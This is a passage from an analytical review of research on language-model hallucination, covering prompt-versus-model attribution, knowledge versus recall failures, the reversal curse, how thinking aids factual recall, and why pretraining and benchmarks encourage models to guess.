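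Hallucination counts as "prompt-dominant" when PS is high and MV is low, and as "model-dominant" when the reverse is true. Two high scores mean a mixed origin, and two low scores mean noise. The cutoffs are the medians of the five models, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV. By these cutoffs, LLaMA 2 (PS 0.091, MV 0.045) is prompt-dominant and DeepSeek 67B (PS 0.060, MV 0.080) is model-dominant.

Changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed is an intervention that can show wording affects the error rate, but not that hallucination, as a process, causes errors. This is because the hallucination rate in the formula counts every output with a factual or logical error as a hallucination.

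The prompts also differ in content. The example of a misleading prompt includes the phrase "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", which adds a false claim. The example of a step-by-step prompt, as printed, includes the sentence "The capital is Bern", which gives the answer away. Some of the gap in hallucination rates between the vague prompts (38.3%) and the step-by-step prompts (18.1%) may come from such additions.

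The reasoning about models has a similar weakness. Anh-Hoang and colleagues treat an error that many models share as a sign that the prompt caused it, but models that learned from similar text can share a false belief. If all five models credited the light bulb to Edison alone, the question would not be the cause.

The paper's categories are unstable. It defines MV as a measure of how models differ on one prompt, yet it gives each model its own MV. The cutoffs are medians, so adding a sixth model could change the label of one of the other five. The paper calls Mistral 7B "mixed-origin", although its scores, 0.078 and 0.053, fall below both cutoffs and should put it in the noise category. The paper also reports hallucination rates for GPT-4 but later says the team did not evaluate that model, so the paper's exact figures deserve caution.

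Even a flawless version of the experiment could not divide responsibility for a single wrong answer between the prompt and the model. If a clearer wording turns a wrong answer into a right one, the original wording contributed to the error, but so did the model, since a better one might have answered correctly anyway. Anh-Hoang and colleagues' joint score for such interactions measures how prompts and models combine across many answers. For a given set of prompts and models, the method can show whether changing the prompt or changing the model would reduce errors more.

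### One cause or several

A broad term can still name a cause. "Food poisoning" covers many different bacteria, but a doctor who diagnoses it has explained the illness and has some idea of how to treat it. One could defend "the model hallucinated" as an explanation in the same way. A fact may have been rare in the training data, poorly stored or not recalled, but in each case the model writes something plausible instead of stopping. Giving the model the fact and training it to abstain are remedies that apply to all three cases.

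Liu and colleagues defend a unified definition on related grounds, saying that it helps predict where a remedy will work. Retrieval, which puts relevant documents into the context, greatly reduces hallucinations on factual questions. It barely helps with running code or navigating a web page, where the answer depends on the current state of the program or page. This prediction is useful, but it also means that errors with the same name need different remedies.

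Gull and colleagues' experiments suggest that different kinds of error respond to different remedies. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B mostly made calculation slips, and turning on thinking raised their scores from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.87 to 0.94 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Supplying the relevant equations did little for GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Sonnet 5, but it raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, which made the most conceptual errors, from 0.81 to 0.88, partly because fewer of its responses came back empty. The evidence for each remedy comes from only one or two models. Alansari and Luqman also conclude from their survey that no single approach eliminates hallucination.

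Abstention comes closest to a shared remedy, but it is only a partial one. Liu and colleagues imagine a program that has to submit a form on a web page but whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it will say that it is unsure how to continue, which avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsent.

The objection is therefore stronger when the question is why the model did not give the right answer. Hallucination as a process can explain why a model made something up instead of admitting it did not know. But users cannot infer from it whether asking again will help, because that depends on the particular cause. A calculation slip may disappear on a second attempt, while an outdated fact will usually recur until the model gets newer information.

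## Missing knowledge and knowledge the model failed to use

Whether a second attempt at a factual question can help depends first on whether the model lacks the answer or has it but failed to use it.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, label a wrong answer HK− if the model lacks the correct answer and HK+ if the model gives the correct answer under other, similar prompts. H stands for hallucination and K for knowledge. They count any factually incorrect answer as a hallucination, even a hesitant one.

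### Testing for knowledge, then provoking an error

Nobody can simply read a fact off a model's weights, so the team judged knowledge by what the models wrote. It tested three small open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, where "8B" means 8 billion weights. It asked them 30,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 30,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google.

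Each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, always after the same three worked examples. An answer counted as right only if the expected words appeared in its first five tokens. The team concluded that the model lacked the knowledge if all six answers were wrong and had it if all six were right. The team left out questions with mixed results, about 5% of the total, because it sees knowledge as a spectrum and wanted to study the two ends.

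In the second stage, the team took the questions a model had answered correctly six times and changed the text that came before each question. Any wrong answer then counted as an HK+ error. The table shows how often each kind of text produced an HK+ error, as a range across the three models.

| Setting | Text before the question | Errors on known TriviaQA facts | Errors on known Natural Questions facts |
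|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Persona | A plea for help in the voice of some character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs half marks | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Snowballing | Three questions with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France | 11–18% | 16–24% |

In the knowledge test, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When told to be truthful, it named the Arctic fox.

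Wrong examples did the most damage. The milder settings are more interesting because the first two contain nothing false or misleading. But besides the new instruction, these two include one worked example where the knowledge test has three, so some of the errors may come from the missing examples. In its own checks, the team found that knowledge labels changed most when it removed all the examples.

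The models also often failed on different questions. On TriviaQA, any two models knew largely the same facts, with an overlap of about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets. Among the facts both knew, their HK+ errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36, so the questions themselves only partly explain the errors.

### Two checks on the distinction

If the two kinds of error are different, they should respond differently to the same remedy. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and setting, but only 1% to 3% of HK− errors.

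The gap is large, but part of it follows from how the team picked the questions. The models had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times and every HK− question wrongly six times, so almost any change of prompt would recover correct answers to some HK+ questions but few HK− questions. In the truthful setting, the models had made their mistakes right after a request for accuracy, and a second request corrected 17% to 34% of them.

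Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tried a remedy that leaves the prompt alone. They recorded the models' internal activity at the end of wrong answers and at the end of right ones, and averaged each set. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Steering pushes the model's internal state (E) away from its average for hallucinations (H) and toward its average for factual answers (F), with strength α. It adds no facts about the question, so it should work only where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors where the model had the answer (HK+) and 5% to 7% of errors where it did not (HK−).

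That is better evidence than the extra sentence, though it comes from the same selection of questions. The 5% to 7% also matters because, unless the steered models were guessing well, some of the supposedly missing facts were in the weights, and six failures under one prompt did not prove them missing.

By this strict test, most wrong answers come from missing knowledge. With the persona prompts, Llama made 767 HK+ errors on TriviaQA and lacked the answer to 7,356 questions, so HK+ errors were about 9% of the total. Even with the snowballing prompts, they were only 19%.

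### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can have the right answer and still give a wrong one a high probability. *HACK* therefore adds a second axis, certainty, and names the four combinations:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here means the model's probabilities and not its wording, so "informed hedging" need not contain a hedge.

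The top left cell is the most troubling, and Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set out to show that it is not empty. They kept the six-answer test for knowledge. They then asked about the known facts again, either after a schoolchild's request for help with a project or after the Alice-Bob story, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty in three ways:

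- The probability of the first token of the answer.
- The gap between that probability and the runner-up's.
- Semantic entropy, for which the model answers several times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and a wide spread of meanings counts as low certainty.

Each measure needs a cutoff between certain and uncertain. The team chose the value t that makes the fewest mistakes if one assumes that right answers are certain and wrong ones are not:

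T* = the t that minimizes (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

The paper set its cutoff for certainty using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers to known facts are rare, so using their natural proportion would have lowered the cutoff and classified more errors as certain.

Even so, 10% to 40% of the errors lay above the cutoff. *HACK* repeated the measurement with 56 more ordinary prompts, of a kind human raters had judged neutral, and found 9% to 43%. These are shares of HK+ errors, which make up a small share of the answers.

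An error could count as "certain" without having a very high probability. For the base version of Mistral, with the child's request, the cutoff was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 27B made its errors with at least as much certainty as the smaller 9B version.

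*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the two prompts to test whether these cases are only noise, since some errors will land above any cutoff by chance. Of all the errors on TriviaQA that Llama made with a high first-token probability under either prompt, 27% occurred under both, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. This rules out pure noise, but it is less clear that these errors are a distinct type, because a wrong answer with a high probability is more likely to recur under a different prompt anyway.

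Sampling again with the same prompt will tend to repeat a confident error, but a different prompt can still produce the right answer, since the model gave it six times out of six in the knowledge test. A rule that makes the model abstain when its certainty is low will not prevent these errors, because the model is confident when it makes them.

### Asking again in other words

Simhi's group starts from right answers and looks for a prompt that spoils them. Kim and colleagues start from a wrong answer and look for a prompt that repairs it. Their short version of the test, which they recommend to other researchers, works like this:

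1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, stop.
2. Write about ten other wordings that mean the same and add no hint.
3. Put each one to the model, with greedy decoding or a low temperature, and mark the reply as right, wrong or uncertain.
4. If any reply is right, the error is a semantic illusion. If none is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, it is a confabulation.

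In an invented example, a tester asks a model, "Who designed the lighthouse at Cape Marrow?" The right answer is Ines Dahl, but the model replies "Robert Stevenson", the name of a famous Scottish lighthouse engineer. The tester then rewords the question ten times, for example as "Who was the designer of the Cape Marrow lighthouse?", but avoids "Which woman designed it?" because that would give a hint. The model answers Robert Stevenson eight times, his son Alan once, and Dahl once.

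That single correct reply makes the error a semantic illusion. If the last reply had also been "Robert Stevenson", the error would have been a confabulation, even though the model named two different people. If the last reply had been "I don't know", the error would have counted as expressed uncertainty.

The full experiment used 30 wordings, three instructions such as "Return a concise answer only", and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 combinations per question. Ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as 30. Their agreement was about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

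Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without search, on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions published by OpenAI. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 62% were classed as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, semantic illusions made up 64%, confabulations 4% and expressed uncertainty 32%.

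After the invitation, few questions were still labelled confabulations, but the models' answers to the original questions had not changed. Each label covers a question and all the replies to it, so one "I don't know" among hundreds of replies is enough to change it. At least 30 of the 32 percentage points in the uncertain group must have come from questions previously labelled confabulations, where the first reply was false and expressed no doubt. This report still counts those first replies as hallucinations. The result does show that the models could often admit ignorance when invited to.

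The 62% is much higher than the 9% that Simhi's approach gives for Llama, mainly because the two studies require different evidence that a model knows a fact. Simhi's group requires six correct answers out of six under one prompt, while Kim and colleagues require one correct answer under any of many prompts. If a model produced a fact only occasionally, Kim's study would count it as a semantic illusion. Simhi's would discard it as an intermediate case or, if the fact never appeared under the one prompt used, classify it as HK−. The studies also use different questions, and SimpleQA is harder than TriviaQA.

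### How existing methods treat each class

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original question, not the rewordings or the labels. Seven of the detectors use an estimate of the model's uncertainty to give each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores.

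| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no invitation to say "I don't know" | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

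The invitation affects only the labels, so the two rows in each pair divide the same kind of answers into different groups. The miss rates also vary widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the difference between 34% and 36% is not meaningful and the 50% is only a rough estimate.

Kim and colleagues count the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because they do not class such answers as hallucinations. That criticism seems too harsh for the rows where the model was invited to say "I don't know". Most answers in that group were false statements in reply to the original question, and the model would have said "I don't know" if invited, so a detector should flag them. The more worrying result is that the detectors missed half of the confabulations that persisted despite the invitation.

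The classes differ most clearly in their correction rates, about 30% against 4% or less. Of the 14 methods, only those that supply outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. Even these methods did better on semantic illusions, although new information should help most with confabulations if they come from missing facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the added material contains the particular fact the model lacks.

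### Luck or knowledge

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, but a model that is guessing will also be right sometimes. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of being right by luck, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance is 10% with ten wordings and 26% with thirty. For p = 5%, it is 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. The real figures are probably lower because different wordings tend to get similar answers, but the 450 combinations in the full experiment allow many more lucky guesses.

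More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse, because one right answer permanently reclassifies the error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. This is correct if "accessible" means that some wording produced the right answer. But if some of those answers were lucky guesses, the share of facts that the models lacked could be higher than 36%.

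In reply to doubts about the labels, they checked that the rewordings added almost no information. This addresses the concern that the rewordings gave hints, but not the concern that the model got lucky. They also note that the labels settle after about ten wordings, whereas luck alone would keep producing new semantic illusions with more attempts. That is a fair point, though a nearly flat curve could still include a few lucky answers.

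A third reply concerns circularity. Confabulations are by definition errors that rewording does not fix, so it might seem trivial that methods fail on them. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods had no access to the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that involve no rephrasing. This partly answers the objection, but the labels still sort questions by how often the model gets them right. Any method that varies the answer will succeed more often on questions the model sometimes gets right than on those it never gets right.

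The frequency of right answers is the strongest evidence that they weren't just luck. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on about five of the 30 wordings and Llama on about four. Guessing with a 5% chance of success each time would produce four or more right answers only about 6% of the time. However, half of the semantic illusions fall at or below those medians, and when a model was right on only one of the 30 wordings, it remains doubtful whether it knew the answer.

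Even a steady success rate can come from partial knowledge. Suppose the model has learned only that the Cape Marrow lighthouse is Norwegian, and picks at random among seven Norwegian designers from its training data. It will name Dahl about one time in seven, close to the rate for the median semantic illusion, without having learned that Dahl designed this lighthouse.

A model can still pass Simhi's stricter test without knowing the answer. If it answers "Robert Stevenson" whenever it is asked who designed a lighthouse, it will score six out of six on any lighthouse he did design.

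As a control, the tester could ask the model about other lighthouses, which would expose both kinds of guessing. If "Ines Dahl" comes up just as often for those, the model is drawing on a pool of plausible names, but if the name comes up mainly for Cape Marrow, the model has linked the two. The tester could also ask what Dahl designed, or offer her name among six other Norwegian designers in a varying order. Success on these questions would be stronger evidence than failure, since a model may have learned a fact and be unable to produce it from the other direction. Wordings written after the first set would give a fairer estimate of the success rate than those used to assign the label.

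Knowledge in this sense may be of little use to the person asking. If five replies out of 30 name Dahl and 20 name Stevenson, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, Stevenson. Only someone who already knows the answer can tell which wording worked.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

All these experiments used small models, mostly from 2024. Kim and colleagues found that labels stabilize after a similar number of wordings in Gemma 3 27B and two of Microsoft's Phi models, but they acknowledge that they tested a limited set of models. Larger models store more facts, so the 62% and 36% figures probably don't apply to the chatbots people use now.

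Evidence suggests that the strongest models also fail to use what they know. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families without web access. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. As an illustration, they describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offer a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because his name and the theory often occur together.

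The researchers also asked about the relevant facts one at a time. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate on the main questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly. The main questions are harder than producing a single name because the model has to compare two people and apply an exclusion. The results show that a model can have the facts and still give the wrong answer, but not how often a simple rewording would produce the right one. Calderon and colleagues tested single facts more directly and found that frontier models encode nearly all of them but still often fail to recall them.

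## Why a stored fact may not come out at first

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall with different questions about the same 2,150 facts, so they could tell whether a model lacked a fact or had stored it but failed to recall it. They took the facts from Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

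To test whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. A chatbot may continue sensibly without naming the bassist, so another version of the test ends the passage with a question asking for the name. Thinking was off, so the model could not work out the answer in writing.

To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four short questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two named Paterson and asked for the band. In each pair, one question stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and the other was more conversational.

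Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade g ignores answers that the grader could not mark clearly right or wrong:

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model counts as encoding a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests. It counts as knowing the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The table shows five of the 13 models, and each figure is a share of all the facts.

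| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled directly | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Increasing a model's size mainly helped it store more facts. Gemma 3 27B stored over five times as many as Gemma 3 1B, but the share of facts it had stored but could not recall was also larger.

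A fact counts as stored after one success with a helpful passage, but as recalled only after four successes without it, so some gap would appear even if a model's answers were merely inconsistent. However, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the cutoff to 0.99. The passages could also help a model guess. They cannot reveal most of the answers, since Gemma 3 1B received the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, but a stronger model might infer more from the clues.

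Strict grading can count correct answers as recall failures. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before additional training and, according to an exact-wording check, wrongly afterward. Of these "wrong" answers, 77% had a problem of format or length. Calderon and colleagues used a grader that compared meanings, which agreed with a grader built on another company's model 98% of the time.

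### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The gap between popular and rare facts was therefore much larger in recall (21 percentage points) than in storage (5 points). Small models such as Gemma 3 4B failed to encode rare facts much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did.

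The researchers compared overall success rates on the formal and conversational questions 104 times and found no statistically significant difference. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording corrects many wrong first answers, because a new wording can fix some answers and spoil others without changing the average.

### Facts that come out in only one direction

GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it failed to name Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this on parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success.

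The way models learn may explain why a stored fact does not always come out at first. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes a model more likely to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but it does not directly train the model to produce "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is".

Real training data may contain a fact in both orders, so Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each stated in only one order, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model correctly answered 96.7% of questions that followed the trained order, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but only 0.1% of those that reversed it. When it had learned a fact with the name first, prompting it with the description made the right name no more likely than a random one. Models could easily reverse a fact given in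 the prompt, so the problem was not simply a failure of logic.

The training method also affects whether a model can recall a fact in reverse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, whose training objective differs from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Adding more text may not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' results on reversed questions.

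Newer models still recall fewer facts when the question is reversed. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when Calderon and colleagues asked about them in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But on multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder, and for nine of the 13 models it was easier. The researchers conclude that models store the link in both directions but cannot always produce the answer.

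That conclusion goes a little too far, because the model can answer a multiple-choice question about Paterson without a stored link from Paterson to the band. One of the options is the band's name, "Love and Money", so the model can start there and check whether the band's bassist was Paterson, which is the direction it learned.

This affects how to read the recall figures, because the storage tests cover each fact only in its original direction. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts counted as not known when the model answered without thinking failed only on the reverse questions. If the reversed fact is treated as something to be learned separately, many of these cases would count as missing knowledge.

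### Right answers that a model almost never writes

A model can give a right answer such a low probability that even a thousand attempts do not produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such answers in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the expected answer was not among them, they added it to the list. They then measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranked the list:

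K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Some of the scores came from the model's output, such as the probability that it would write an answer or call it true. Another came from a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's internal activity.

For example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The published example has two right answers and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities put three pairs in the correct order, for a K of 0.375, while the classifier ordered all eight correctly. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

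Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the expected answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model had not produced the right answer in any form and gave it a probability below 1%.

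The classifier learned from labeled examples, so its scores may partly reflect how plausible an answer looks. Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it. Still, scoring by plausibility alone would not often rank the right name above every wrong answer the model had produced.

A model that has stored a fact often goes wrong at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model finish. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens.

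The first token of an answer is also a hint. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris. As a control, the team compared the right start with a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and had a similar probability. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, against 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer, but their advantage over chance was modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably good guesses.

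Training can make a model more likely to give a stored fact on its first attempt. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering questions correctly without reasoning first. Accuracy on facts absent from this training rose by about 27% in relative terms. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, it rose from 30% to 46%. After training, one or two attempts found about as many right answers as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 attempts, the original models found nearly as many as the trained ones, so the training had mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already give. It did not help on SimpleQA, where accuracy had started at only 4% to 5%.

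### What thinking recovers

Many chatbot users can turn on thinking, which helped models recall facts in tests by Calderon and colleagues. In the seven Gemini and GPT-5 models, which were trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not directly know. The rate was below 20% for facts the model had not encoded.

The figure for missing facts is based on few cases in the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts. GPT-5 mini is a better test because it failed to encode about 360, and it recovered 19% of them.

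In the strongest models, roughly 10% to 20% of all the facts were accessible only through thinking. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. With thinking, models also failed to recall some facts that they had recalled without it.

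*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports the same overall effect in three open models. Suppressing the models' thinking lowered their scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking is clearly useful in a long calculation, but naming a band's bassist does not seem to take any steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking might help with recall too.

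In the models trained to think, thinking raised the share of questions they answered correctly almost every time, so more varied answers cannot be the main reason it helps. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times, more variety might produce two right answers out of eight, but it cannot make the model right nearly every time. The Gemma 3 models, which reason step by step only on request, were more likely to be right at least once when they reasoned but less likely to be right consistently, as would be expected if reasoning made their answers more varied.

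**Inference from other facts.** A model might infer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, even if it never stored that fact, because it knows that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. The low recovery rate for missing facts is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

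Ma and Hewitt provide further evidence against it. They trained a model to think before answering trivia questions, and its score on TriviaQA rose from 60% to 70%. Its written reasoning did not look consistently better, and often the only change was that the model reached the right answer sooner.

Thinking may help the model recall a fact it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues prefer this explanation, which fits both the greater consistency and the higher recovery rate for encoded facts. By itself, though, it does not explain how writing more text makes a fact easier to recall.

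### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two ways this could happen. The first is extra computation. A model processes each token through all its layers, and later tokens can use the results, so even meaningless text lets it compute more before answering. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had it answer.

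The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on 1,000 questions about spouses, authors and similar facts. Normal thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler provided most of the gain from thinking when the model had one attempt. Writing "Let me think." only once helped less, so the filler's length mattered, not just having thinking switched on. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

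In one case, the model gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the thinking contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search the model could not run. Full-length filler also produced the correct year, but a single "Let me think." did not.

Filler contains no written argument, so these gains cannot come from reasoning on the page. They do not rule out inference inside the network.

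The other mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. The content of the thinking seemed to matter as well as its length, because no amount of filler matched real thinking on the paper's overall measure, which gives most weight to results over many attempts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or linked an answer to it. With thinking off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of the same length. It still did better when they removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

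One example is a question about the 10th king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla. It gave the right answer, Birendra, after a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king after filler text. This is not a pure example of priming, because listing nine kings in order changes the question from who was 10th to who came after the ninth, which is close to inference.

### When the recalled facts are false

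A model can also invent the facts it uses to prime itself. Gekhman and colleagues used a second model with web search to check the facts in each stretch of thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate of attempts with false facts against the rate of those without and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where a slope of 1 would suggest no difference. Attempts with false facts were still wrong more often, but question difficulty probably explained much of the original gap. The researchers did not insert false facts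 to see whether the answers got worse, so a causal link is likely but not proven.

Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. However, the fact checks relied on web search, and a chatbot with web search could look up the answer directly.

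## Why models learn to guess and keep guessing

Failure to recall a fact explains why a model doesn't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of writing "I don't know". In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. According to OpenAI's preprint, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although his birthday is in autumn.

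Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model a tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training could remove this tendency, they argue, but developers judge models by tests on which a guess scores better than an admission of ignorance. They prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem, while the claim about tests depends on a short calculation and an assumption about how developers choose between models.

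### Sorting valid statements from errors

The theorem compares writing statements with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues call this the is-it-valid problem. It has these parts:

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p is the source of the training text. It never produces an error.
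- p̂ is the pretrained model, and p̂(x) is the probability that it writes the statement x.
- The test for the classifier is half valid statements, drawn from p, and half errors, drawn evenly from E.

Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test items it labels wrongly, and err is the share of errors in the text it writes, then

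err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. On a yes-or-no question the term equals 1 and the bound is useless, so the paper treats multiple-choice questions separately.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. Let T be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often such statements appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the source.

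The proof deals with each kind of labeling mistake in turn:

- **Errors that the model labels valid.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model labels it valid only if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
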